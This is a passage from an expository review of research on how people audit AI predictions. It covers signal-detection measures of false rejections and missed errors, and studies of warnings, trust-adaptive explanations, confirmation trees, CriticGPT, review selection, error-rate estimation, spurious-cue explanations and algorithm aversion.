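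The harm from a false rejection likewise depends on what happens next. If a specialist re-examines every rejected scan, a false rejection takes up a few minutes of the specialist's time. If rejected scans go back into a queue, a false rejection may delay the patient's treatment, and it lengthens the queue for everyone else. A rejection rate that was reasonable when the specialist had spare time may therefore be too high once the queue is full.

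Some false rejections are wasteful no matter how serious a missed error would be, because they don't help people catch more errors. The overseers in *Beyond Accuracy* caught nearly every error with or without labels on the reviews. When the labels were missing, they rejected more correct recommendations but caught almost no additional errors.

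## How the review procedure changes both kinds of mistake

Few changes to a review procedure work as well as naming the restaurants did in *Beyond Accuracy*. Many only make people more likely to reject outputs, or more likely to accept them, regardless of whether the outputs are correct.

### Warnings and obstacles

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) tested three ways of making people think twice about a language model's advice. About 400 people answered two hard reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two photographed jars. They answered each question alone, read advice from GPT-4o, and then answered again. The researchers randomly assigned good or bad advice.

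A control group got plain advice. A second group got the same advice with a disclaimer at the end that began "Remember to verify this information". A third group got the same advice with uncertainty highlighting, which coloured the words the model had given a low probability. The fourth group got an implicit answer. On the LSAT, this was an argument for one option without naming it, and for the jars, it was a calculation without its last step.

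In the table, keeping one's own answer counts as rejecting the advice. The table covers only cases where the first answer differed from the advice, so its rates are not comparable with those from the bird experiments. For the jars, moving more than halfway towards the advice counts as accepting it. The values of d′ and c are calculated from the published rates.

| | LSAT R | LSAT F | LSAT d′ | LSAT c | Jars R | Jars F | Jars d′ | Jars c |
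|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 44% | 34% | 0.26 | 0.28 | 39% | 20% | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Disclaimer | 56% | 29% | 0.70 | 0.20 | 47% | 26% | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| Highlighting | 62% | 48% | 0.36 | −0.13 | 42% | 20% | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Implicit answer | 63% | 42% | 0.53 | −0.07 | 55% | 55% | 0.00 | −0.13 |

On the LSAT questions, all three changes made people reject more wrong advice. With highlighting, they also rejected much more of the correct advice, so highlighting mostly made them more willing to reject advice whether it was right or wrong. This may be because an improbable word is weak evidence of a wrong answer. A model can split its probability between two synonyms and still give its conclusion a high probability.

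The implicit answer did worst on the jars, where people ignored good advice as often as bad. They had to finish the calculation to find out what the model recommended, and many seem not to have bothered. This kind of obstacle can make people reject advice without judging it.

Only the disclaimer appeared to both raise R and lower F, and only on the LSAT. Bo and colleagues measured appropriate reliance as the share of good advice people followed divided by the share of bad advice they followed. The disclaimer raised this ratio from 1.17 to 1.62, the only significant improvement among 12 comparisons. A rough 95 percent interval for the rise in d′ is about −0.1 to 1.0, and the result depends on just two questions.

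Like any general warning, the disclaimer could raise d′ only by making people check more carefully, but people who saw it spent about as long on the advice as the control group did. So its benefit on the LSAT may well be due to chance.

The ratio can be misleading because it rises when people become more suspicious, even if their sensitivity stays the same. If the control group had kept its d′ of 0.26 and lowered its c to the highlighting group's −0.13, its ratio would have risen from about 1.2 to 1.3.

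On the LSAT, participants' confidence rose more after they had wrongly followed or wrongly ignored the advice than after they had decided correctly. So they would have missed many of their mistakes if they had been asked to recheck only the decisions they felt unsure about.

### Support that depends on the person's trust

A permanent warning has the same effect on people who already distrust the model as on those who trust it too much. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) varied the help according to how much each person trusted the AI at that moment.

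For each of 30 problems, participants gave an answer, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence score, and answered again. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Laypeople answered science questions with two options, and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms.

Doctors' trust in the AI at the start of a problem predicted both kinds of mistake. Doctors who had disagreed with the AI accepted 26 percent of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8 percent when it was lower. They rejected 68 percent of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40 percent otherwise. These results are consistent with doctors needing less reason to reject a prediction as their trust falls.

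The researchers then tested two kinds of explanation. When trust was below 5, participants saw reasons for the AI's answer, and false rejections fell by 13 to 31 percent. When trust was above 8, they saw reasons why the answer might be wrong, and misses fell by 10 to 23 percent. The sum of the two error rates fell by 19 to 36 percent when trust was high, so false rejections must also have fallen in at least one setting.

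The last result suggests that people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. GPT-4o wrote the explanations, and its objections may have been less convincing when the answer was correct, which would give people evidence about whether an answer was right. But participants who saw supporting reasons also had to wait 15 seconds before answering, so the wait may have contributed to that part of the result.

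Showing the same explanations on every problem worked less well. Doctors made less accurate decisions when supporting reasons were always on screen than when they saw no explanations.

#### Steadier thresholds

Support of this kind can reduce both errors even if auditors' sensitivity doesn't improve. Suppose an auditor has a d′ of 1 and switches between c = −1 when distrustful and c = 1 when trusting. Averaged over the two values of c, the auditor misses 38 percent of the wrong predictions and rejects 38 percent of the correct ones. An auditor with the same d′ who stays at c = 0 has a rate of 31 percent for each error.

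Srinivasan and Thomason found a similar drop when they replaced the simulated AI with a real language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B. With 30 people in each group, explanations that varied with the user's trust lowered the sum of the two error rates from 83.5 to 68.2 points when trust was low or high. False rejections fell from 65.1 to 44.4 percent when trust was low, and misses fell from 56.4 to 42.4 percent when it was high. They do not report misses at low trust or false rejections at high trust, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from steadier thresholds.

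#### Slowing people down

The researchers also tested delays without explanations on the science questions. When trust was high, people had to wait ten seconds after seeing the AI's answer before they could give their own. This reduced overreliance and improved their decisions. When trust was low, people saw the message "AI is thinking..." for ten seconds before the answer appeared. This did not reduce underreliance or improve their decisions.

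These results leave open whether slowing down also helps people who trust the AI too little. When trust was high, the wait came after the answer, so people had something to examine, while the message shown when trust was low came before the answer. That message was also misleading, because the AI did no extra thinking. A fairer comparison would give distrustful people ten seconds to examine the answer.

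All of this requires knowing how much the person trusts the AI. In the experiments, people rated their trust after every problem. Estimates based on the history of right and wrong answers had a correlation of about 0.5 at best with these ratings, too low to reliably identify moments of high or low trust. The experiments also told people the correct answer after each problem, which many workplaces could not do.

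### Showing evidence without a recommendation

Another approach is to never show people the model's answer. In hypothesis-driven support, the software lets people explore the evidence for and against several possibilities and reach their own conclusion. One group in Benk and Miller's word-theme experiment worked this way.

Recommendations lowered people's thresholds for saying that a theme was present. In the hypothesis-driven group, however, the threshold was only 0.09 below that of people without help, a difference that could be due to chance. Benk and Miller conclude that hypothesis-driven support preserves people's own standard of evidence. Another group got a recommendation and tools for exploring alternatives, but its threshold was still 0.21 below that of people without help, so the tools alone did not prevent the shift.

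That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. The 95 percent interval for the hypothesis-driven group runs from about −0.21 to 0.03, which includes the shift of −0.19 among people who saw a plain recommendation, so the two groups may not differ.

It is also unclear whether the shift was harmful. People without help had a c of about 1.16, so they were very reluctant to report a theme. If about half the word sets contained a theme and both mistakes mattered equally, the best c would be 0, and the recommendations moved people closer to that. Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias, but that requires a standard for where the threshold should be.

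People who explored the evidence took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for people who saw a plain recommendation. The extra time might eventually help, since the hypothesis-driven group's d′ improved most between the training and test phases. But that group was not measurably more accurate by the end of the experiment.

People who never see a prediction cannot accept or reject it, so this kind of support replaces auditing. An organisation that also wants to use the model's answer has to add it afterwards.

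### Separate judgements, then a tie-breaker

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simple procedure called the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI judge the case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person makes the final decision, also without seeing the AI's answer.

#### The arithmetic

Suppose there are two possible answers, people are right in a share h of cases, the model is wrong in a share e, and all errors are independent. Let R and F describe how disagreements end: R is the share of the model's wrong answers that the procedure rejects, and F is the share of its correct answers that it rejects. The share of final answers that are right is then:

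accuracy = h(1 − e) + heR + (1 − h)(1 − e)(1 − F)

The first term covers cases where the person and the model are both right. The second covers cases where only the person is right and the procedure rejects the model's answer, and the third covers cases where only the model is right and the procedure accepts its answer.

The formula covers advice as well as the tree. With advice, R and F describe how people respond when the model contradicts them. In the tree, the second person simply solves the case, so R = h and F = 1 − h. Substituting these values gives:

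accuracy of the tree = h² + 2h(1 − h)(1 − e)

This is the accuracy of a majority vote among two people and the model. In the earlier example, where people are right 85 percent of the time and the model 95 percent, it is 96.5 percent. The tree overturns the model only when two people independently disagree with it, so it rejects 72 percent of the wrong predictions and 2 percent of the correct ones. One person comparing answers would reject 85 percent of the wrong predictions and 15 percent of the correct ones.

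The tree is more accurate than the model alone if:

(1 − e) / e < (h / (1 − h))²

The tree improves on a model when the model's odds of being right are lower than the square of people's odds. People who are right 85 percent of the time have odds of 5.7 to 1, which square to about 32 to 1, so the tree improves on any model that is right less than 97 percent of the time. If people are barely better than a coin toss, the tree improves on almost no useful model.

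#### When advice wins

Advised people have to tell good advice from bad, while a tie-breaker only has to solve the case. If people and the model are equally accurate, the best threshold for advised people facing a disagreement is c = 0. At that threshold, they do better than the tree only if d′ exceeds 2z(h), which is 1.05 for people who are right 70 percent of the time, 1.68 at 80 percent, and 2.56 at 90 percent. More accurate people need a higher d′ because they would also make better tie-breakers.

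If the model is much more accurate than people, advice can outperform the tree even when people cannot tell the model's errors from its correct answers. Someone who always follows the model is as accurate as the model, whereas a weak tie-breaker lowers the tree's accuracy. If people are more accurate than the model, advice outperforms the tree only if they are both sceptical and good at recognising when the model is right and they are wrong.

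Berger and colleagues compared the two procedures on ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, including diagnoses of skin cancer, judgements of news headlines and predictions of rearrest. The tree was more accurate on all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. In 16 comparisons with advice that came with an explanation, the tree did better in 11 and worse in three. Those three all involved spotting fake hotel reviews, where the AI was far more accurate than people.

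The next table shows what happened in disagreements, averaged over the datasets. Berger and colleagues count accepting advice as the positive response, so c has the opposite sign here.

| When the first person and the AI disagreed | Person who saw the advice | Independent tie-breaker |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong AI answers rejected (R) | 80% | 47% |
| Correct AI answers rejected (F) | 66% | 29% |
| d′ | 0.43 | 0.48 |
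| c | −0.63 | 0.31 |

The tie-breakers were hardly better at telling the AI's errors from its correct answers. They did better overall because they had no first answer to defend and so sided more often with the AI, which was usually right. The tree missed more of the AI's errors than advised people did, but it avoided many more false rejections.

A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that the tree was no more accurate than the AI alone. Both were right in 77 percent of cases, compared with 69 percent for people alone and 72 or 73 percent for advised people. With independent errors, the same averages would have put the tree at about 81 percent, so shared mistakes probably eliminated the expected gain. Involving people may still be worthwhile, because the tree beat the AI in some datasets and ensures that a person agrees with every decision, which law or ethics may require.

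The tree also needs more labour. In these datasets, 22 to 49 percent of cases went to a second person as a tie-breaker, while the advised people worked alone. The tree's accuracy depends heavily on who the tie-breaker is. For people in the bottom third, a tie-breaker from the top third made the tree 17 points more accurate than advice. With a tie-breaker from the bottom third, the tree was 1 to 3 points less accurate than advice, whoever gave the first answer.

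The researchers simulated the tree by combining answers that people had given separately. A real tie-breaker would know the case was disputed and might work harder on it or expect a trick. The signal detection model correctly predicted the winner in 37 of 41 comparisons, but it used acceptance rates measured in the same data, so this result checks the arithmetic more than it tests whether the model can predict winners on new tasks.

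### Machine critics

A second opinion can also come from software. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to write comments on errors in ChatGPT's answers, mainly computer code. CriticGPT is now several model generations old, but the study clearly shows how catching more errors can produce more false alarms.

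To get code with known errors, the researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and describe each bug. Contractors then rated several critiques of each program. The researchers trained a second model to predict these ratings, and trained the critic to write critiques that the second model would rate highly.

CriticGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code without help. The contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each program. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors did worse mainly because they wrote fewer comments, and also because they sometimes didn't know a particular code library.

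#### Real bugs and false ones

Longer critiques caught more bugs, but they also contained more trivial complaints and more "hallucinated" bugs, which did not exist. To control this, the researchers had the critic write 28 critiques of each program and kept the one with the highest value of:

predicted rating + (length setting × number of passages criticised)

Increasing the length setting favours critiques that raise more points, so they include more real bugs and more false ones. Lowering it does the opposite. The setting works much like a threshold for objecting, and the researchers say they do not know which value is best.

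At a given level of completeness, people working with the critic raised fewer false alarms than any version of the critic working alone. They started from the critic's comments and could delete, edit or add to them. They often deleted comments and seldom added any. The resulting critiques were about as complete as the critic's own but contained fewer false or trivial complaints.

The number of false complaints doesn't show how often the critic leads people to reject good code, because all the test programs had known bugs. An auditor who rejected one because of an imaginary bug would still have been right to reject it. To measure false rejections, researchers would need to include programs without bugs.

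*Beyond Accuracy* provides that measurement for newer models on a different task. When its overseers saw a four-step summary, they rejected 99 percent of the wrong recommendations and 50 percent of the correct ones. Suppose a person then checks each rejection and upholds 90 percent of those of wrong recommendations and 20 percent of those of correct ones. The overseers and the person together would reject 89 percent of the wrong recommendations and 10 percent of the correct ones. If one in ten recommendations were wrong, adding the person's check would result in 10 more missed errors and 360 fewer false rejections per 1,000 recommendations than using the overseers alone.

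This division of labour works only if people can check an objection more reliably than they can find the error themselves. A comment that points to one line of code may make that possible. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that a confident objection may also mislead someone into rejecting a correct answer they would otherwise have accepted.

#### Errors in "flawless" answers

The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of it not code. When the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the help of the critique. In 24 percent of these cases, the person agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When second contractors reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly low ratings to only 6 percent.

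The 24 percent figure covers only answers that the critic had selected, unlike the 6 percent figure, so the critic did not necessarily make people four times as good at finding errors. Part of the difference probably comes from the critic selecting worse answers, and part from people seeing its comments.

### Choosing which predictions to review

Organisations often have too many predictions for people to check, so a program can choose which ones to send to a person and accept the rest automatically. The review budget is the share of predictions that people can check, and error capture is the share of the model's errors found among those predictions. Random selection with a budget of 20 percent captures about 20 percent of the errors, so a selection rule is useful to the extent that its error capture exceeds its budget.

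*Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate, 2026) measures two ways that selecting predictions for review can fail. The audit risk ratio is the share of wrong predictions that are not sent to review, so error capture is 1 minus this ratio. The audit cost ratio is the share of correct predictions that are sent to review. Both ratios describe the selection rule and do not measure what the reviewer then decides.

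Their selection rule uses the fact that equally accurate models can disagree about the same case. They train several copies of a model that differ only in random details, such as the order of the training examples. The program averages the copies' predictions and measures how far the average is from 50 percent. It then subtracts a penalty if small changes to the input make the predictions vary, and sends cases with a low score to a person.

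In one test, the task was to decide whether two sentences meant the same thing, and about 17 percent of the predictions were wrong. With a single model, about 40 percent of the errors were not sent to review. This fell to about 25 percent with three models and about 15 percent with all 100, with most of the improvement coming from the first ten. The larger groups also sent more correct predictions to review, so they caught more errors partly because they flagged predictions more readily.

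The researchers capped the review budget at 15 percentage points above the error rate, or about 32 percent of predictions in this test. If the 100 models caught 85 percent of the errors within that budget, at least 46 percent of the predictions sent for review were wrong.

#### Using a second record of the same case

Comparing two accounts of a case can also reveal errors. In *The record is part of the task*, Ihshaish, Mayhew and colleagues (2026) studied reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, each of which has the original account and an analyst's short synopsis. They trained one classifier on the accounts and another on the synopses to predict whether the main problem was with the aircraft. The classifiers gave different predictions in 11.3 percent of the test cases.

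Selecting cases by this disagreement caught more errors than selecting the same number of least confident predictions, at every selection rate from 1 to 30 percent. The two records may contain different information, while a confidence score comes from a single reading of one record.

The result may not carry over to ordinary screening. The researchers balanced the test so that half the reports concerned aircraft problems. The analyst who wrote the synopsis also assigned the category that counted as correct, so the synopsis could reflect a decision already made. Ihshaish and colleagues therefore suggest using the method to check categories that an analyst has already assigned.

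The same paper shows why predictions counted as errors should be checked again. Engineers examined 168 predictions from GE Aerospace repair data that disagreed with the record of which part had been replaced. They attributed only 35 of the disagreements to the model. In 126 cases the technician's written report was inconsistent with the parts record, and the other 7 involved faults outside the available categories. These proportions are uncertain because the engineers could see the predictions and did not examine cases the model got right. Still, an auditor who accepts a prediction that disagrees with the parts record may be counted as missing an error when the mistake is in the records.

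#### Capture and recall

Banerjee and colleagues assume that people correctly judge every case they receive. Auditors do not, so the share of all errors that the whole procedure catches is:

total recall = error capture × the auditor's recall on the captured errors

Likewise, the total false rejection rate is the audit cost ratio multiplied by the auditor's false rejection rate on the correct predictions in the pile.

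Suppose 100 of 1,000 predictions are wrong, and a program selects 200 for people to review, including 60 of the wrong ones. An auditor who rejects 80 percent of the wrong predictions they review (R) and 10 percent of the correct ones (F) would catch 48 errors, so total recall is 48 percent (60 percent of 80 percent). The table compares this with other ways of using the same auditor, and with a case where the selected predictions are harder to judge, so that R falls to 50 percent and F rises to 20 percent.

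| Per 1,000 predictions, 100 of them wrong | Errors in the pile | Errors caught | Correct predictions rejected | Precision of rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review all 1,000 | 100 | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| Review 200 at random | 20 | 16 | 18 | 47% |
| Review the 200 selected | 60 | 48 | 14 | 77% |
| Review the 200 selected, if they are harder | 60 | 30 | 28 | 52% |

Selection raises the share of wrong predictions in the pile from 10 to 30 percent, which makes a rejection more likely to be right. It also lowers the amount of evidence an auditor needs to reject a prediction. If both mistakes are equally bad, an auditor reviewing everything should reject only when the evidence is at least 9 times as likely to come from a wrong prediction as from a correct one, while about 2.3 times is enough in the selected pile. Auditors may also search more carefully when errors are common.

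The problem in the last row is realistic because people tend to struggle with the same cases as the model, as they did with the low-confidence questions in the experiment by Xu and colleagues. A program that selects low-confidence cases for review may therefore give people the cases where they can help least.

Selection also leaves the auditor with less evidence. If every prediction under review has a low confidence score, a low score no longer helps the auditor tell wrong predictions from correct ones. The auditor needs other information, such as a patient's history or a second record.

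The predictions outside the pile get no human check. In the example, 40 errors remain among the 800 predictions that the program accepts, and some may be obvious to a person, as when a classifier confidently mislabels an everyday object. To estimate error capture, the organisation has to check a sample of these predictions. A random sample of 100 would contain about five errors, and the check would find them all only if the auditor recognised every one.

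## From checking predictions to trusting the model

Organisations may also want to use their auditors' verdicts to judge the model itself. But the share of predictions that auditors reject depends on the auditors as well as the model, so a model with 20 percent of its predictions rejected may not be worse than one with 5 percent rejected. Even when auditors are good at checking single predictions, their rejection rate can be a misleading measure of the model overall.

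### Estimating a model's error rate from audits

Let r be the share of all predictions that the auditor rejects. It consists of the errors the auditor catches and the correct predictions they wrongly reject:

r = eR + (1 − e)F

The table applies this formula to the two groups of volunteers in Nguyen and colleagues' bird experiment, using the classifier's real error rate of 11.4 percent.

| | Same-species group | Five-species group |
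|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels rejected (R) | 22.3% | 49.3% |
| Correct labels rejected (F) | 9.0% | 20.2% |
| All labels rejected (r) | 10.5% | 23.5% |

If a manager used r as the classifier's error rate, the estimate would be almost right for the volunteers who caught only 22 percent of the errors, but twice the true rate for those who caught 49 percent.

The same-species figure is close only because that group's two kinds of mistake nearly cancel out. Per 1,000 labels, the group accepts 89 wrong ones and rejects 80 correct ones. These volunteers would reject 9 percent of the labels from a classifier that was always right, and only 16 percent from one that was wrong half the time.

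A better auditor's rejection rate can be just as misleading about how often the model is wrong. The auditor described earlier, who solves 85 percent of cases and rejects every answer that differs from their own, would reject 18.5 percent of the predictions of a model that is wrong only 5 percent of the time.

An organisation that knows R and F can correct for this by solving the equation for e:

e = (r − F) / (R − F)

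Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It gives 11.4 percent for both groups of volunteers, but dividing by R − F also magnifies any error in r. With n audits, the standard error of the estimate is:

√(r(1 − r) / n) / (R − F)

| | Perfect auditor | Five-species group | Same-species group |
|---|---|---|---|
| R − F, in percentage points | 100 | 29.1 | 13.3 |
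| 95% margin of error after 1,000 audits, in points | ±2.0 | ±9.0 | ±14.3 |
| Audits needed for a margin of ±2.0 points | 1,000 | 21,000 | 53,000 |

After 1,000 audits by the same-species group, the organisation could not tell whether the classifier made no errors or was wrong a quarter of the time. The five-species group gave the better estimate of the error rate after the correction, although its raw rejection rate was further from the true error rate.

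These margins assume the organisation knows R and F exactly. If the same-species group's F were one point higher than the organisation believed, the estimate would rise from 11.4 to about 18 percent. R and F come from a few hundred judgements each, so even with unlimited audits the margin would be about 18 points for the same-species group and 12 for the five-species group.

The rates can also change while the model stays the same. If the organisation replaced the same-species photographs with the five-species ones, rejections would more than double, and a manager who tracked only the rejection rate might think the classifier had deteriorated.

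Having a specialist check a small random sample is usually better. If the specialist were always right, 200 labels would give a margin of error of about 4 points, narrower than either group could achieve with 1,000.

### Recognising a bad model from its explanations

Explanations can reveal problems that no error count would show, such as the newsgroup classifier's reliance on the word "Posting". To test whether people notice such problems, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf was in snow and no husky was. On 60 new photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom.

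Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning saw ten predictions, eight of them correct. The two errors were a wolf without snow, labelled "husky", and a husky in snow, labelled "wolf". The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with explanations showing which parts had most influenced each prediction, and answered the questions again.

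| Students, out of 27 | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 | 3 |
| Mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 | 25 |

The predictions were the same both times, so someone auditing them one by one should have accepted the same eight and rejected the same two. The explanations instead showed the students how the classifier was likely to behave on other photographs.

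The experiment tested only a bad classifier, so it did not measure how often people reject a good one. Seeing any explanation might have made the students more suspicious. The sample was also small, and nearly half the students had thought of snow before seeing an explanation.

Another experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues avoids the problem of general suspicion by having people choose between two models. They compared the newsgroup classifier with a version trained after the researchers had removed many of the misleading words. On held-out newsgroup messages, the original was 94.0 percent accurate and the retrained version 88.6 percent. On a new collection of web pages about atheism and Christianity, the original was 57.3 percent accurate and the retrained version 69.0 percent. Online workers saw six documents with up to six highlighted words for each classifier. Most picked the retrained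 version, which did better on the web pages, whereas anyone choosing by held-out accuracy would have picked the original.

Workers did much better with documents that a program had selected than with random ones. The program scored each word's importance based on its total weight across all the explanations. It then added documents one at a time, each time choosing the one whose explanation covered the most important words not yet shown. An auditor who checks predictions in the order they arrive may go through many before seeing one that reveals the problem.

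None of the paper's experiments with people measured whether explanations help them tell correct predictions from wrong ones. The researchers studied trust in single predictions only with simulated users. They defined a prediction as untrustworthy if removing certain unreliable features would change it, so even a correct prediction could be untrustworthy.

#### Cues that nobody suspects

Snow is easy to see, and it appeared in half the wolf-and-husky photographs. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when people don't know which spurious cue to look for. A spurious cue is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to the task. They mention a hip-fracture detection model that relied on scanner type.

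Researchers trained models on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, after adding a cue to every training image of one class. The cue was a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background. They counted a model as relying on the cue if adding it to other images made the model predict that class more than 85 percent of the time.

Heatmaps usually highlighted the tag when a model relied on it and the image contained it. A heatmap can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image, so someone who doesn't suspect the tag may never look at an image that contains it. Heatmaps were unreliable for the blurred background even when the researchers knew it was there.

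Heatmaps also gave false alarms. The researchers compared each heatmap with an ideal one that highlighted only the tag, on a scale where identical images score 1. Depending on the heatmap method, the average similarity on tagged hand X-rays was 0.65 to 0.81 for models that relied on the tag and 0.46 to 0.61 for models that ignored it. A person who saw the tag highlighted could reject a sound model.

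Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They warned roughly half the participants of possible spurious cues. The explanations were heatmaps, scores for how much the model relied on named concepts, or influential training images. The table shows the median answers.

| Explanation | No warning: sound model | No warning: model relying on a cue | Warning: sound model | Warning: model relying on a cue |
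|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the group that received a warning and saw concept scores clearly rejected the model that relied on a cue. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that explanations can confirm a visible cue that someone already suspects but are poor at revealing an unknown one.

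Among people who saw concept scores, the warning lowered the median rating of both models by one point, so the gap between them stayed the same. The warning may have made people more suspicious of any model, much as some explanations make people more likely to reject any prediction. However, a median on a five-point scale is a coarse measure and could hide a real improvement.

### What people infer from a few answers

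Most users guess how a model will do on other questions from the few answers they have seen, without ever seeing an explanation chosen to represent the whole model. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 such guesses about questions from 79 tasks, including mathematics, law and moral reasoning. Each person estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and then revised the estimate.

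For most random pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. Vafa and colleagues therefore looked for pairs more likely to change beliefs, and trained a program on the results to predict when beliefs would change. For 10,000 random pairs, the program predicted a change 46 percent of the time after a wrong answer and 32 percent after a correct one.

Reacting more strongly to errors than to correct answers can be reasonable. Suppose a model's accuracy is equally likely to be 95 percent or 65 percent. Before seeing any answers, a person should expect the model to be right 80 percent of the time. One correct answer should raise that to 83 percent, while one wrong answer should lower it to 69 percent. Errors are rarer than correct answers here, so each one is more informative.

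People can still generalise badly. In one example, Llama-2 70B, a language model from Meta, correctly tracked the positions of players who swapped places in a soccer match. People who saw this became more confident that it would correctly answer an almost identical question, but it got that one wrong.

To measure how well such beliefs match a model's abilities, Vafa and colleagues scored each question as:

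yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if not, b is the person's belief that it will answer correctly, and α is the weight given to wrong answers. By the same rule as for confidence scores, the person should use the model only when b is at least α / (1 + α), which is 50 percent for α = 1 and 99 percent for α = 99. The researchers rescaled the average score to run from 0 to 1.

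| Language model | Score at a 50% threshold | Score at a 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 had the best score of eight models when right and wrong answers counted equally, and the worst when errors mattered most. At the 99 percent threshold, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt the model on questions it gets wrong. Vafa and colleagues suggest that more capable models make people overconfident, so people use them for questions the models cannot answer.

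The differences at the 99 percent threshold are very small, and they come from 500 sampled question pairs and beliefs that the program predicted. The language models are also several generations old. The result is evidence that a more accurate model can be harder to use safely, but it is weaker evidence that today's best models are.

#### Algorithm aversion

Seeing a model make errors can also lead people to abandon it even when it forecasts better than they do. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) showed this in five studies of statistical forecasting models. In the first, 361 people predicted how successful business-school students had been, as a percentile of their class. Some first saw 15 of the model's forecasts with the true results, some saw the results of their own forecasts, some saw both and some saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend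 on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students.

The model was more accurate in every study. People made 15 to 29 percent more error than it did when forecasting students' success, and 90 to 97 percent more when ranking US states by airline passengers. Yet in all four studies that varied what people saw, those who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than those who had not. Most people who saw both their own results and the model's had seen the model do better, but they too were less likely to choose it.

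The effect also appeared when people chose between the model and another participant, so it did not depend on their wanting to defend their own forecasts. Seeing the model's results lowered confidence in the model in all four studies, while seeing a person's larger errors lowered confidence in that person in only one.

Dietvorst and colleagues first ran the airline study with 410 people, then repeated it with 1,036 because some of their similar earlier studies had produced weaker results. The larger study found the main effect again. Among people who had seen the model outperform them, the drop was too small to rule out chance in the smaller study but was clear in the larger one.

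These models were also much less impressive than the bird classifier. In the first study, people earned a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth. Ten of the model's forecasts would have earned $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for the participants' own, so the model missed that range more than 80 percent of the time. People who had not seen its results may have expected too much of it. Those who had seen them were justified in losing some confidence, but they were wrong to choose a forecaster that was even less accurate.

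*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found in three further studies that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. Letting staff who audit a model reject single predictions might likewise make them more willing to adopt it, even if their rejections did not improve its accuracy.

### Trusting a model and still checking it

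People can trust a model and still check its answers. Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Humans, AI, and Context*, interviewed 20 regular users of Merlin, a free app from the Cornell Lab of Ornithology that identifies birds from photographs and sound recordings. Most said it was right at least nine times in ten. They trusted it because of their own experience with it and the laboratory's reputation.

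But they did not accept every identification. They were more doubtful when the suggested species was rare in the area or the bird was one of the many small brown ones that even experts confuse. Some compared their photograph with the app's reference pictures, looked for a bird the app had identified only by sound, or asked more experienced birders.

Four participants ignored identifications they could not confirm. If the app is right nine times in ten even in those cases, they discarded about nine correct answers for every wrong one. The ratio is probably lower, because unconfirmed identifications are likely to be wrong more often than others. A false rejection also does little harm if the only result is a missing entry in a personal list of sightings.

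Three participants who knew little about birds could not check the app's identifications. One had seen no errors but added, "I don't know enough to know if it would be making mistakes." Beginners who accept every identification will find no errors, however many the app makes, so their good experience is weak evidence that it works.

Kim and colleagues also asked about higher-stakes situations. If a vet could not identify a sick bird, some participants would have tried the app and then checked its answer elsewhere. Others doubted it would work, and one pointed out that its training photographs probably included few sick birds. Participants' trust therefore depended on what they would use the app for as well as on the app itself. The researchers interviewed only people who still used Merlin, and they did not observe how often or how well participants checked its answers.

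#### Reported trust and actual decisions

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, measured both what people said about a model and what they did with its predictions. The 298 participants used grades, family background and other records to judge whether each of 15 university students would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI predicted each student's outcome and was right about 11 of them. Participants saw the AI's prediction at once in the one-step version, but gave their own answer first in the two-step version. Within each version, about half also saw the three features that best supported the prediction.

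At the end, participants rated their trust in the AI on a questionnaire with a five-point scale. The correlation between these ratings and the share of predictions each participant had accepted was only 0.25 (95 percent interval 0.14 to 0.35). Spillner and colleagues conclude that reported trust and reliance are distinct and that researchers should measure them separately.

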